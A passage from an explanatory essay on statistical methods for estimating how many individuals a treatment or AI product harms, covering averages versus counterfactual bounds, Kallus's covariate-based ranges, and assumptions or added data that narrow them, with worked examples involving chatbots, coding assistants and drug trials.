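This argument is weakest in assuming that meeting the standard of care is enough. Medicine may rely on averages only because trials cannot measure anything closer to the individual. In that case, the standard defines what we can reasonably demand of doctors, but not what counts as harm.

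### Finer averages

Evaluators who take this view would look for covariates that separate people who do better with the system from people who do worse. For example, evaluators of a companion chatbot could estimate its average effect on loneliness separately for people who were already lonely and people who were not. If the chatbot made the already lonely people lonelier on average, the evaluators could recommend against it for that group without estimating how many individuals it harmed.

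Dawid and Senn also cover two complications:

- If a patient's covariates are unknown, the doctor should use the overall average. Guessing them gains nothing, because averaging over the possible values gives the overall recovery rate again.
- If there is not enough treatment for everyone, it should go first to patients with the largest subgroup average effects. Treating a patient adds exactly that amount to the expected number of recoveries.

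An invented example from Mueller and Pearl shows how valuable a good covariate can be. In a trial, 49% of men survive with a treatment and 21% survive without it. Mueller and Pearl combine the trial with records of men who chose for themselves, and deduce that the treatment kills the 21% of men who would survive without it. They argue that averages alone would miss this harm. Dawid and Senn consider combining the data in this way implausible in practice.

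Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that the same data show which men are at risk:

| Men who would | Share of all men | Survive if treated | Survive if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the treatment | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Decline it | 30% | 0% | 70% |

Comparing average outcomes among men who would decline the treatment shows that it is disastrous for them. Treating everyone would save 49% of the men, while following each man's own choice would save 70%.

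Deciding by averages also doesn't require a trial's exact recovery rates to apply to other patients. Dawid and Senn doubt that they do, since the people who enter trials are rarely typical. But choosing between two options requires knowing only which has the better average, and setting priorities requires knowing only which subgroups benefit most. These comparisons may hold for other patients even if the exact rates do not.

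### Harm hidden inside a subgroup

Even very fine subgroups may contain people whom the system harms, as in Dawid and Senn's example. One answer is that a doctor who cannot tell these patients from the rest cannot spare them without also denying treatment to the larger number it helps. Sarvet and Stensrud's rejoinder adds the mathematical result that trial data alone can prove a treatment harmed somebody only if they also prove that it made the average outcome worse. When researchers add records of people who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment, the combined data can prove harm only if the treatment worsens the average outcome among those who would choose it or among those who would decline it. Similarly, when covariates are recorded, Kallus's formula puts the lower end of the range above zero only if at least one subgroup does worse on average. Evaluators who check every subgroup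 average will therefore find any harm that the trial can prove.

This is a strong reply about proven harm, but it does not limit how much harm is possible. An evaluator who looks only for subgroups with worse averages would treat a system that might harm 21% of people the same as one that could harm at most 1%.

The share harmed can matter even to someone who decides by averages. If doctors could identify everyone whom the treatment harms and leave them untreated, the recovery rate would rise by the share harmed. In Dawid and Senn's example, the rate is 49% and would become somewhere between 49% and 70%. The upper end is the most that better covariates could achieve, which may help a developer decide whether to look for them.

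### When the average effect is zero

Kallus objects that a change with no average effect may still harm many people. This does not directly contradict the view, which does not require every individual to be unharmed. Under the interventionist definition, such a change is acceptable if no known group does worse, and so is leaving things as they are.

But Kallus also gives practical reasons for caring about harm to individuals when the average effect is zero. A change that harms many users may affect their later behaviour, the company's reputation or its operations. Supporters of averages can reply that a trial can measure these outcomes too. If harmed users complain or cancel their subscriptions, the trial can compare average rates of complaints and cancellations. This works for consequences that appear during the trial, but it could miss a loss of trust that builds up over several years.

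Fairness is harder to handle with averages alone. Evaluators can compare average effects between recorded groups, such as older and younger users, but Kallus is concerned with fairness to individuals as well as to observable groups. In the half-and-half test, the change might affect nobody, or it might help half of all users at the expense of the other half. Many people would see a moral difference between the two. In his interview with Vovk and Shafer, Dawid calls the idea that algorithmic fairness needs counterfactuals a possible danger. Like the averages, Kallus's bounds could not show which outcome had happened, but they would show that the change might have helped half of all users and harmed the other half.

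### Monitoring and redress

Averages are well suited to monitoring a system after its release. Developers can track how often bad outcomes occur among users and compare that rate with the rate in a similar group without the system. Sarvet and Stensrud consider it an advantage of the interventionist approach that everyone can observe a policy's results this way.

The comparison group needs to be measured at the same time and in the same setting. Dawid and Senn cite the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, in which some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others with ibuprofen. The two parts had nearly identical protocols, yet their patients differed in important ways from the start, and outcomes differed between the parts even among patients on lumiracoxib. Comparing this year's chatbot users with the control group of an old trial could be at least as misleading.

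Deciding on redress requires asking whether the system caused this person's injury, which is a question about the past. Dawid distinguishes such questions about the causes of effects from questions about the effects of causes, which forecasts can answer. He admits to Vovk and Shafer that he still needs some kind of counterfactual for the first kind of question, and that he dislikes this but has no alternative.

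Sarvet and Stensrud argue that the law may need counterfactuals less than its language suggests. American courts ask whether a patient would have avoided injury "but for" the doctor's actions. On one interpretation, the doctor is liable only if it was certain at the time that the patient would be injured with the treatment and not without it. A trial could show this without counterfactuals, because every treated patient of that kind would be injured and no untreated patient would be.

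That test would not compensate the users in the earlier example, in which a chatbot raised the rate of psychiatric admissions from 0.2% to 0.3%, because admission was never certain for any of them. Yet the chatbot caused at least 1,000 of the 3,000 admissions per million users. A more generous scheme might compensate users if the chatbot more likely than not caused their admission. But if nothing else is known about an admitted user, the probability that the chatbot caused the admission could be anything from one third to one, so the two rates are not enough to tell whether that user qualifies.

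## The case for reporting the share harmed as a range

Kallus wants a company that has finished an A/B test and is deciding whether to give everyone the new version to be able to flag a change that may hurt many users, whatever its average effect, because such harm bears on fairness and can also damage the company's reputation and operations. Supporters of averages, by contrast, think a decision maker doesn't need to know the share harmed.

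Kallus (2023), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, adds that the problem is especially relevant to online platforms. After a test, a platform usually either drops a new feature or gives it to everybody. Average effects are often small, so many users may be worse off even when the average is slightly positive. Kallus argues that platforms generally can't give each subgroup whichever version suits it better on average, because tailoring a product to every recorded covariate is infeasible for operational, ethical or reputational reasons.

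Kallus also responds to the economists Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge, who argue that a policymaker should choose between two options by comparing their distributions of outcomes, which a trial reveals. In Kallus's view, this treats the decision as a choice between two lotteries. Someone concerned with equity also cares whether the same people would do badly under both options.

### Why a single figure would be spurious

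An analyst would need an added assumption to give a single number for the share harmed in the half-and-half test, such as that B makes nobody worse off (0%) or that each user's two potential outcomes are independent (25%). The test results fit both figures equally well, so Kallus recommends reporting the narrowest range the data support.

He proves that a trial can fix the share at a single value only if, in practically every group of people with the same covariates, everyone would have the same result under at least one of the two options. For example, if every user in a group would renew under A, then any who fail to renew under B must be worse off under B, and researchers can count them directly. Recorded covariates almost never predict outcomes this well.

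### How covariates narrow the range

Kallus himself calls a range of 0 to 50% "very crude and uninformative". Covariates can narrow it. Analysts apply the simple bounds within each group of people who share the same covariates, then average the results, giving larger groups more weight. If p0(x) and p1(x) are the success rates without and with the system in group x, the range is:

average of max(0, p0(x) − p1(x)) ≤ share harmed ≤ average of min(p0(x), 1 − p1(x))

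Suppose half the people in a trial of a coding assistant are novices and half are experts, and the outcome is whether they finish a task on time. The assistant raises the novices' success rate from 10% to 50% and lowers the experts' from 90% to 50%.

| Group | Success without | Success with | Smallest share harmed | Largest share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Experts | 90% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
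| Average of the two groups | | | 20% | 30% |
| Pooled data, ignoring experience | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The pooled data are identical to those from the half-and-half test, but separating the groups rules out both zero and 50% as the share harmed. The experts' success rate falls by 40 percentage points, so at least 40% of them must be harmed. The only users who can be harmed are the 10% of novices who would succeed alone and the 50% of experts who fail with the assistant, so the share must be below 50%. Kallus proves that the new range is sharp.

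A covariate can help even if the system has the same average effect in every group. Suppose there are equal numbers of novices and experts, and novices succeed 10% of the time and experts 90%, with or without the assistant. The pooled range is again 0 to 50%, but analyzing the groups separately narrows it to 0 to 10%. A covariate that predicts who will succeed is enough to lower the upper end, but raising the lower end requires one that identifies a group that does worse on average with the system. Dividing people into finer groups never widens the true range, although it can make the range harder to estimate.

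The same method works for scores. Suppose half of all users gain 1 standard deviation on average, the other half lose 0.8, and scores in each half follow bell curves of equal spread. The overall average gain is 0.1 standard deviations. Bounds from the pooled scores put the share harmed between about 6% and 89%. Applying the bounds to each half separately narrows the range to about 16% to 81%, which is still very wide.

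### Proof of harm behind a positive average

With a yes/no outcome, the lower end of the range depends only on groups that do worse on average. Analysts multiply each of these groups' share of the population by its average loss, then add up the results. In the coding example, experts make up half of the population and lose 40 percentage points on average, so the lower end is 20%.

Gains in other groups cannot reduce this figure. If the assistant instead raised the novices' success rate to 70%, the overall success rate would rise from 50% to 60%. The share harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 40% based on the pooled data alone, but separate data for the two groups would still put it between 20% and 30%. A company that looked only at the overall average would see a ten-point improvement, even though at least a fifth of users would fail because of the assistant.

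With only two groups, anyone who compared their averages would notice the experts' loss. But when researchers record dozens of covariates, including continuous ones such as age, almost no two people share the same values, so there is no short list of subgroups to check. The lower end of the range combines all the subgroup losses into one number.

Subgroup average effects alone are not enough to calculate the upper end of the range, which also depends on success rates. An assistant with no average effect in any group could harm at most 10% of people if everyone's success rate were 10%, but up to 50% if everyone's success rate were 50%.

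The bounds also apply to tailored policies. In the original example, giving the assistant only to novices would raise the overall success rate from 50% to 70%, but between 0 and 10% of people would still receive the worse of their two options. Kallus shows that this share could always be zero if the policy gives each group the option that works better for it on average, so we can never prove from trial data that such a policy gives anyone their worse option.

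### Estimating the two ends

Analysts have to estimate each group's success rates from a limited sample. The obvious method is to train a model to predict success from covariates and plug its predictions into the formula, but errors in the predictions carry over to the bounds. Suppose a system has no average effect in any group, and the errors in the predicted effects follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About half of the predicted effects will be negative by chance, and the formula will give a lower bound of about 4% of people harmed, even though the correct lower bound is zero.

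Kallus gives two further reasons to distrust this method. Flexible machine-learning models improve slowly as samples grow, so the bounds also improve slowly. And if the model is still wrong in very large samples, the analyst does not know in which direction the bounds are wrong. For instance, a model that smooths over real differences between groups can make the range too wide.

His alternative uses the model to sort people and relies on their actual outcomes to measure harm. For the lower end, the procedure is:

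1. Divide the participants into several parts, for example five, and set one part aside.
2. Use the other parts to train a model that predicts the average effect from covariates.
3. In the part set aside, flag the participants whose predicted effect is negative.
4. Give each participant a score based on the flag and the actual outcome. If a coin toss decided who got the system, each flagged participant who succeeded scores +2 in the comparison group and −2 in the group with the system. Everyone else scores 0.
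5. Repeat this for each part and average the scores over all participants.

In a coding trial with 100 novices and 100 experts, a good model would flag the experts. Of the 50 experts without the assistant, 45 succeed and score 2 points each, for a total of 90. Of the 50 with it, 25 succeed and score −2 each, for a total of −50. Dividing the combined 40 points by all 200 participants gives 20%, the correct lower end of the range. The variation between scores gives the margin of error for this estimate. Kallus's full score also uses predicted success rates, which reduces random error.

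Small mistakes in the model now matter much less. They mostly change the flags of people whose true subgroup effect is close to zero, and those people add almost nothing to the average whether or not they are flagged. Cross-fitting, which means training and scoring the model on different participants, removes another source of bias. Without it, a few chance failures could lead the model to flag a group, and the same failures would then count as evidence that the system harmed that group.

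For the upper end, the model predicts which of the two limits, p0(x) or 1 − p1(x), is lower for each participant. The actual outcomes then provide an estimate of that limit.

In a randomized trial, a badly trained model still produces valid bounds, apart from sampling error, but they may be wider than necessary. If the model fails to flag people who do worse on average, or flags people who do better, the estimated lower end can only fall. If it chooses the looser of the two upper limits for some people, the estimated upper end can only rise, because both limits are valid. Kallus calls this property double validity. It requires either correct probabilities of receiving the system or a correct model of success rates, and researchers running a randomized trial know the probabilities because they set them.

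### Tests on simulated data

Kallus tested the method on simulated people with seven covariates, varying how strongly the covariates predicted outcomes. When they predicted nothing, the true range was 0 to 50%. As they became more predictive, the range shrank towards a single point at 25%, where the four types of person are equally common and the covariates determine everyone's type. Kallus never specified how the two potential outcomes were paired, so with weaker covariates the simulation had true bounds on the share harmed but no single true value.

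*Path-specific harm decomposition* includes a simulation that specifies how each person's score with treatment is paired with their score without it. The treatment harmed 22% of people, and the best possible range for that share was about 8% to 33%. In 300 simulated studies of 5,000 people with three covariates, the plug-in method's intervals covered that whole range only 7% of the time, while a corrected, cross-fitted method's intervals covered it every time. Both methods' intervals always contained the true 22%, even when the plug-in intervals missed part of the range.

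The corrected method's estimated range averaged 29 percentage points wide with three covariates and 34 with ten, although the best possible width was about 25 points in both cases. Extra covariates that add little information can therefore make the estimated range wider.

### French job seekers

Kallus also applied his method to a large French experiment by Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Marc Gurgand. The experiment randomly assigned unemployed people to standard services, an offer of intensive counselling from a public agency, or a similar offer from private agencies. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Some people declined the counselling, so the results describe the effect of the offer.

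Replacing the private programme with the public one raised the share who found work by 1.22 percentage points, from about 25% to 26%. Without covariates, the share harmed by the change could be anywhere from 0 to about 25%.

Kallus then added covariates such as age, education, work experience, region and reason for unemployment. The lower end rose from zero to above zero, and the lower limit of its confidence interval was also above zero. The same happened for the changes from standard services to private counselling and from standard services to public counselling. For the reverse of the first change, from public to private counselling, the simple bounds already gave a lower end of about 1.2%, because the average outcome got worse.

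The covariates did not narrow the ranges much. Across all six possible changes between the three programmes, the estimated lower ends were at most about 6%, while the upper ends were roughly 22% to 26%. The study therefore provides evidence that each change would leave some people without a job they would otherwise have found, but little evidence about whether that group is a few per cent of job seekers or a quarter.

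### The worst-affected fraction

Another way to describe the risk is by the average effect on the worst-affected tenth, quarter or half of people. If everyone were ranked by individual effect, from the largest loss to the largest gain, this would be the average over the bottom fraction α. In finance, this kind of average is called conditional value at risk.

For a yes/no outcome, Kallus shows that it depends only on the share harmed and the average effect:

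average effect on the worst-affected fraction α = max(−1, −share harmed/α, 1 − (1 − average effect)/α)

The paper reverses a sign in the last term when it states this formula, but its proof supports the version above. The value is −1 if α is no larger than the share harmed, because everyone in the fraction then goes from success to failure. For a larger α, the fraction also includes people the system does not affect, so the loss is spread over more people. The last term applies once the fraction also includes people the system helps.

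In the original coding example, the average effect is zero and the share harmed is 20% to 30%. The table gives the resulting changes in success rates.

| Worst-affected fraction | Pooled data only | Novices and experts separated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −100 to 0 points | −100 points |
| 25% | −100 to 0 points | −100 to −80 points |
| 50% | −100 to 0 points | −60 to −40 points |
| 80% | −25 to 0 points | −25 points |

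These figures restate the range for the share harmed in a form some decision makers may find easier to use. The measure is more informative when the outcome is a score, because it reflects the size of losses as well as their number. In an example from Kallus, scores follow the same bell curve with and without a treatment. The average effect on the worst-affected tenth is zero if everyone keeps the same rank, but a loss of 3.5 standard deviations if the ranks reverse.

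Subgroup average effects set a minimum for the average loss among the worst-affected tenth of people. Analysts calculate it by ranking people by the average effect in their subgroup and averaging the lowest tenth of these effects. The true loss cannot be smaller, because averaging within subgroups can hide individual losses but cannot exaggerate the loss in this tenth. How much larger it is depends on how effects vary among people with the same covariates, which a trial does not reveal.

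For the French change from private to public counselling, Kallus estimated this average for every fraction of the population. The overall effect was +1.22 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. At the same confidence level, he found that a group defined by covariates, making up 56% of job seekers, did worse on average. The change cannot have harmed even half of this group, because only about 25% of all job seekers would have found work under the private programme.

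The plug-in method greatly exaggerated the losses in this study and gave confidence intervals that were far too narrow. It averages the lowest predictions, which tend to include those with the largest negative errors.

### Splitting harm by causal path

A companion chatbot might comfort a user directly but also lead them to see friends less often. *Path-specific harm decomposition* extends Kallus's bounds to such cases. It separates indirect harm, which passes through an intermediate variable such as time with friends, from direct harm, which does not.

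The method compares three outcomes for each person:

- the outcome without the chatbot
- the outcome with the chatbot, if time with friends stayed as it would have been without it
- the outcome with the chatbot, including its effect on time with friends

The chatbot does direct harm if the second outcome is worse than the first, indirect harm if the third is worse than the second, and total harm if the third is worse than the first.

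The direct and indirect shares do not add up to the total share harmed. Suppose half of users go from well to badly to well across the three outcomes, and the other half go from badly to well to badly. The direct and indirect shares are then both 50%, but the total is zero because every user ends where they started. A developer who saw only the total would not know that each path harms half of users, because the other path cancels the harm.

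Estimating this decomposition requires stronger assumptions than estimating the total share. In a trial that randomizes access to the chatbot, researchers never observe the second outcome for anyone whose time with friends changes because of the chatbot. To estimate how often that outcome would be good or bad, they must assume that no unrecorded factor affects both time with friends and loneliness, though an outgoing personality could easily affect both.

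*Path-specific harm decomposition* applies the method to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that randomly offered poor families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. The outcome was adults' psychological distress, and the intermediate variable was neighbourhood poverty.

| Kind of harm | Estimated range | Range including sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 32% to 46% | 27% to 54% |
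| Indirect, through neighbourhood poverty | 4% to 94% | 0% to 97% |
| Total | 34% to 48% | 31% to 52% |

If the estimate is right, the vouchers worsened the mental health of at least 31% of adults, although earlier studies had found that they improved it on average. There is reason to doubt the estimate, because its range for total harm is about 14 percentage points wide, which is remarkably narrow for an outcome measured as a score. If scores within each covariate group followed bell curves of equal spread, a range that narrow would require the voucher offer to shift a typical group's scores by nearly three standard deviations, up in some groups and down in others. Effects that large seem implausible, so errors in the learned distributions may account for much of the apparent harm. The method did well in simulations, but the simulated treatment had very large effects compared with the random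 variation in outcomes.

### Who is harmed

A range for the share harmed does not identify the people harmed. In the coding example, between 40% and 50% of experts are worse off with the assistant, but nothing in the data distinguishes them from the other experts. Kallus suggests starting with the groups whose average effect is negative and describing how they differ from everyone else. This could help a developer redesign the product for experts, although some experts may gain from the current version.

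The results also depend heavily on which covariates researchers record. When Kallus reanalysed the French change from private to public counselling using only age, school dropout, African origin and residence in the Paris region, he no longer found a significant loss in any fraction of the population. Those four covariates were too few to separate the job seekers who did worse on average from those who did better. A lower end of zero may therefore mean only that the researchers recorded the wrong covariates.

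Finally, the range describes only the people in the study. If a chatbot trial recruits too few heavy users, analysts can give more weight to the ones it did recruit, as long as recorded covariates explain who joined. But if the heavy users who joined differ in unrecorded ways from those who didn't, reweighting will not correct the range, and the share harmed among all users could lie outside it.

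## The case for narrowing the range with assumptions or further data

A range can be too wide to act on. If 21% of people recover without a treatment and 49% recover with it, the share harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 21%. With an average gain of 0.1 standard deviations on a score, it could be as high as 96%. Analysts can narrow such ranges by assuming something about how Y(1) and Y(0) are related, or by adding another kind of data. Because the methods below can give 0%, 11% or 21% for those recovery rates, depending on what analysts add, it matters whether data could show that an assumption is false.

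### Monotonicity

The strongest assumption is that the system makes nobody worse off, which sets the share harmed to zero. The opposite assumption, that it makes nobody better off, sets the share to p0 − p1 for a yes/no outcome. Under either assumption, the share harmed is at the lower end of the range.

Assuming that a system harms nobody does little to help estimate how many people it harms, but it is more useful for counting the people helped. Doctors often calculate the "number needed to treat" as 1 divided by the average effect, which is 3.6 patients for an effect of 28 percentage points. Mueller and Pearl object that this is the number treated for each patient helped only if the treatment harms nobody. If it may harm some, the trial data are consistent with any number between 2 and 3.6.

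Wu and Wang point out that monotonicity can leave a wide range for the share harmed when outcomes are scores. Suppose nobody gains from the system, and scores follow the same bell curve in both groups except that the average is 0.1 standard deviations lower with the system. The share harmed could be anywhere from 4%, if those people lost a lot and the rest stayed where they were, to 100%, if everyone lost a little.

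Data can refute monotonicity. If any subgroup does worse on average with the system, the system must harm somebody, which is how Kallus found evidence of harm among French job seekers. Mueller and Pearl describe another test using records of people who chose for themselves whether to use the system. If a system harms nobody, giving it to everyone must work at least as well as letting people choose, and letting people choose at least as well as withholding it. In their invented drug example, 70% of men survive when they choose for themselves but only 49% when everyone gets the drug, so the drug must kill some men. Passing the test doesn't prove that a system harms nobody, because benefits to some people can hide harm to others.

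Monotonicity is easier to defend when it concerns one step in how a system works. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study AI systems that give an expert a shortlist of possible answers, such as diagnoses, and require the expert to choose from it. They assume that an expert who would pick the right answer from a long list would also pick it from any shorter list that still includes it. The system can then harm a decision only by leaving out the right answer when the expert would have picked it alone. Researchers can count these cases from experts' unaided answers, before anyone uses the system.

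Suppose an expert working alone classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and the shortlist omits the right answer for 50 of those 800. If we assume the expert would still classify the other 750 correctly with the shortlist, the share harmed is exactly 5%. No experiment can verify this assumption, because it concerns two answers that the same expert would give to the same image, one with the shortlist and one without.

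Straitouri and colleagues also consider a weaker version of this assumption, that for any given image, experts are on average at least as likely to be right with a shorter list that includes the right answer. An experiment can test this version, but it gives only a range for the share harmed. If the shortlist includes the right answer for 150 of the 200 images that the expert gets wrong alone, the share harmed is between 5% and 20%. The range spans 15 percentage points because the shortlist might turn some of the expert's right answers into wrong ones and some wrong answers into right ones. Using data from two studies of human predictions, Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between making decisions more accurate and keeping this kind of harm low.

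### Independence and positive correlation

Another option is to assume that a person's results with and without the system are independent. The share harmed is then p0(1 − p1), which is 11% for the two recovery rates and 25% for the half-and-half A/B test.

Independence is hard to believe, since many of the same things affect both outcomes. A skilled programmer is more likely than a beginner to finish a task on time, with or without an assistant. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, therefore suggest assuming only that the correlation between the two outcomes is not negative. Under this assumption, p0(1 − p1) becomes the upper end of the range, which narrows the range in the recovery example from 0 to 21% to 0 to 11%.

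They also give a formula for any correlation r:

share harmed = p0(1 − p1) − r × √(p0(1 − p0) × p1(1 − p1))

With the two recovery rates, this is 10.7% minus 20.4% times r. The rates themselves restrict r to between about −0.51 and 0.53.

| Correlation between the two outcomes | Share harmed |
|---|---|
| −0.51 (lowest possible) | 21% |
| 0 | 10.7% |
| 0.2 | 6.6% |
| 0.4 | 2.6% |
| 0.53 (highest possible) | 0% |

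If an analyst is unsure about the correlation, they can ask experts for a plausible range. If the experts put it between 0.2 and 0.4, the share harmed is between 2.6% and 6.6%. Some users are therefore harmed even though the average effect is a gain of 28 percentage points, a combination Wu and colleagues call paradoxical. The trial alone could never establish that anyone is harmed, so the evidence of harm comes entirely from the experts' judgement that the correlation is no higher than 0.4.

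Wu and colleagues argue that the ends of the original range are implausible. In the recovery example, the share of patients harmed can be 21% only if no patient would recover both with and without the treatment, and it can be zero only if no patient would recover without the treatment but not with it. This is a good reason to doubt the exact endpoints, but the share could still be close to either one if only a few patients were exceptions.

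The correlation also may not be positive. A companion chatbot might make isolated people less lonely while drawing sociable people away from their friends. People who do well with it would then tend to do badly without it.

A trial cannot rule out independence by itself, because p0(1 − p1) always lies within the range that the two rates allow, but covariates sometimes make it possible. Suppose an assistant raises the success rate of novices from 10% to 90% and lowers that of an equal number of experts from 90% to 10%. The pooled success rate is 50% with or without the assistant, so a correlation of zero or more would imply that at most 25% of people are harmed. But the drop among experts means that at least 80% of them are harmed, which is 40% of all users.

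#### Scores

For scores, many people can be worse off even when the correlation is high. Suppose again that the system raises the average by 0.1 standard deviations, and that the two potential outcomes follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of a bell curve. The individual effects then follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation, and the share harmed is the area under that curve below zero.

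| Correlation | Standard deviation of individual effects | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 24% |
| 0.999 | 0.04 | 1% |

The share falls slowly because an average gain of 0.1 is small compared with the variation in effects. At a correlation of 0.9, effects typically differ from the average by nearly half a standard deviation, so a gain of 0.1 moves few people from a loss to a gain. Even at a correlation of 0.99, about a quarter of people would be worse off, though most of them only slightly. Few questionnaires produce a correlation that high, even when the same people fill them in twice under the same conditions.

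These figures also rely on the normal distribution. Wu and Wang note that a correlation alone does not determine how two continuous outcomes are paired. In the earlier example, 4% of people jump to the top and the other 96% are harmed. The correlation there is about 0.6, but a bivariate normal distribution with the same correlation implies that 46% are harmed. Trial data cannot be used to tell these two cases apart.

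#### Luck

Independence is more plausible for the part of an outcome that is pure chance, which is where Beckers assumes it. In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) apply the same idea to people who differ in hidden ways that affect both outcomes.

This assumption provably does not narrow the range on its own, but it does when combined with a limit on how predictable people are. Suppose that every user in the half-and-half test, whatever their hidden characteristics, has at least a 10% chance of doing well and at least a 10% chance of doing badly under each version. The share harmed must then be between 9% and 41%, instead of between 0% and 50%.

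The lower end is above zero even if version B changes nobody's chances. A user with a 90% chance of doing well under either version has a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) of doing well under A and badly under B. Many people would hesitate to blame B for that bad luck, so an evaluator who adopts this assumption should explain that the share harmed includes it.

Data can show that the assumed minimum is too high. If only 5% of all users did well under B, for instance, they could not each have had at least a 10% chance of doing so. But no minimum above zero can be confirmed this way, because the trial results are always compatible with hidden causes fully determining each user's outcome.

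### What people choose for themselves

In a trial, researchers decide who gets the system, while a survey or set of records shows what happens when people decide for themselves. In 2000, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published a method for combining the two kinds of data. It makes no assumption about the correlation between the two potential outcomes, but it requires that both sources describe the same population and that each person's outcome with the system be the same whether they chose it or a researcher assigned it.

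Mueller and Pearl's simplest example is a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. Either the drug affects nobody, or it saves some people and kills equally many. A survey then shows that nobody dies when patients choose for themselves. If the drug had no effect on anyone, choosing could not have prevented the deaths, so the drug must save 10% and kill another 10%.

Their main example is the drug that kills 21% of men, although survival in the trial is 49% with it and 21% without it. In the survey, 70% of men choose the drug, and 70% of both choosers and decliners survive. The share harmed follows in three steps:

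1. Men who choose the drug and survive make up 49% of all men (0.7 × 0.7). The trial shows that only 49% of men would survive if everyone took it, so none of the decliners would survive with the drug.
2. Men who decline the drug and survive make up 21% of all men (0.3 × 0.7). The trial shows that only 21% would survive if nobody took it, so none of the choosers would survive without the drug.
3. The 21% who decline and survive would therefore die if they took the drug. Nobody else would survive without it, so the share harmed is exactly 21%.

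Women have almost the same results in the trial, with survival rates of 48.9% and 21%. In the survey, 70% of women also choose the drug, but only 27% of them survive, compared with 70% of the decliners. The same arithmetic gives a very different result:

| Women who would | Share of all women | Survive if treated | Survive if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the drug | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Decline it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

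None of the women who chose the drug would have survived without it, and all of the women who declined it would have survived with it, so the drug harms no women. From the trial alone, the share harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 21% for each sex. Adding the survey data narrows it to 21% for men and 0% for women.

Exact answers like these are rare. Let s be the share of people who do well when everyone chooses for themselves. The general lower end for the share harmed is:

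max(0, p0 − p1, s − p1, p0 − s)

The term s − p1 counts people who do well when they choose for themselves but would do badly if everyone had the system. They must have declined the system, and it would have harmed them. Sarvet and Stensrud observe that this term is an average effect, the difference between letting people choose and treating everyone. The term p0 − s counts people who would do well if nobody had the system but do badly when they choose for themselves, so they must have chosen it and been harmed by it.

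The survey also adds two upper limits:

- Anyone harmed either chooses the system and does badly, or declines it and does well. The share harmed cannot exceed these two groups combined.
- Anyone helped either chooses the system and does well, or declines it and does badly. This limits the share helped, and subtracting the average effect turns it into a limit on the share harmed.

In the half-and-half test, suppose that half of all users choose version B and that 60% of users do well with the version they choose. The lower end of the range for the share harmed rises from 0 to 10%, while the upper end stays at 50%. B must therefore harm some users, even though its average effect is zero, but most of the range remains.

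#### Whether the two sources fit together

Some results would contradict the assumptions. If 71% of the men who chose the drug had survived, these survivors would make up 49.7% of all men, more than the 49% who survive when everyone takes it. That cannot happen if both sources describe the same men with the same outcomes. The figures in the example are at this limit because Mueller and Pearl chose them to give exact answers. A small error in either source would produce a contradiction or a range instead.

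Smaller mismatches can go unnoticed. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that medical experts rarely assume that people respond the same way inside and outside a trial. Taking part creates hopes and fears, and researchers select participants by strict health criteria. In a chatbot trial, people who have to use the product may put less effort into it than people who sought it out. Anyone using the calculation would then mistake this difference in effort for evidence about who is harmed.

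#### The reply from supporters of averages

Sarvet and Stensrud used each man's choice to take or decline the drug as a covariate to show which men it would kill. They also call the original comparison unfair because Mueller and Pearl used the survey to calculate counterfactual harm but ignored it when calculating average effects. For women, too, average effects lead to the same conclusion as the counterfactual calculation. The drug raises survival by 27 percentage points among women who choose it and 30 points among those who decline it, so both groups should take it.

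Sarvet and Stensrud add that the exact answer for men depends on everyone who declined the drug being certain to die with it, and everyone who chose it being certain to die without it. Building on Dawid and Senn, they show that the combined data can fix the share harmed at a single value only if at least one outcome is certain among those who chose the drug and at least one is certain among those who declined it, which is seldom true of real patients or users.

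Researchers could also treat choice as a covariate in a simpler study that doesn't require matching a trial to a separate survey. Dawid and Senn note that some experiments can record what participants would have chosen. A company testing a chatbot could ask everyone before random assignment whether they would use it, then compare average effects between the two groups. However, people do not always do what they say they would.

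### Several studies

Trials in different places can also reveal how people's outcomes with and without the system are related. *The Promises of Multiple Experiments* relies on the assumption that, among people with the same outcome without the system, the outcome with it does not depend on which study they are in. People who would have done well without the system must therefore face the same risk of harm in every study. The method also requires the studies to differ in how many such people they include.

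Suppose two trials test the same tutoring system. Without it, 80% of students pass in the first trial and 40% in the second. With it, 26% fail in the first trial and 38% in the second. Let a be the chance of failing with the system among students who would have passed alone, and b the chance among students who would have failed alone. Each trial gives an equation:

0.8a + 0.2b = 0.26

0.4a + 0.6b = 0.38

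The only solution is a = 0.2 and b = 0.5. The system harms 20% of the students who would have passed alone, which is 16% of all students in the first trial (0.8 × 0.2) and 8% in the second (0.4 × 0.2). Taken separately, the first trial allowed a harmed share of 6% to 26%, and the second allowed 0% to 38%.

The second equation adds information only because the pass rates without the system differ. Splitting one trial into two random halves would not help, since both halves would have the same pass rate apart from chance.

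The answer is sensitive to the key assumption. Suppose the system actually harms 30% of the students in the second trial who would have passed alone, perhaps because it suits their syllabus less well. The failure rate there would be 42%, and solving the equations would give a = 0.18. The analyst would report that the system harms about 7% of students in the second trial, when the true figure is 12%, and could not detect the mistake from the two trials.

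A third trial can test the assumption. In the original example, the failure rate with the system must equal 0.5 − 0.3p0 under the assumption, so if 60% pass alone, 32% should fail with the system. A rate of 32% would support the assumption without proving it, while a rate of 40% would be evidence against it unless sampling error could explain the gap.

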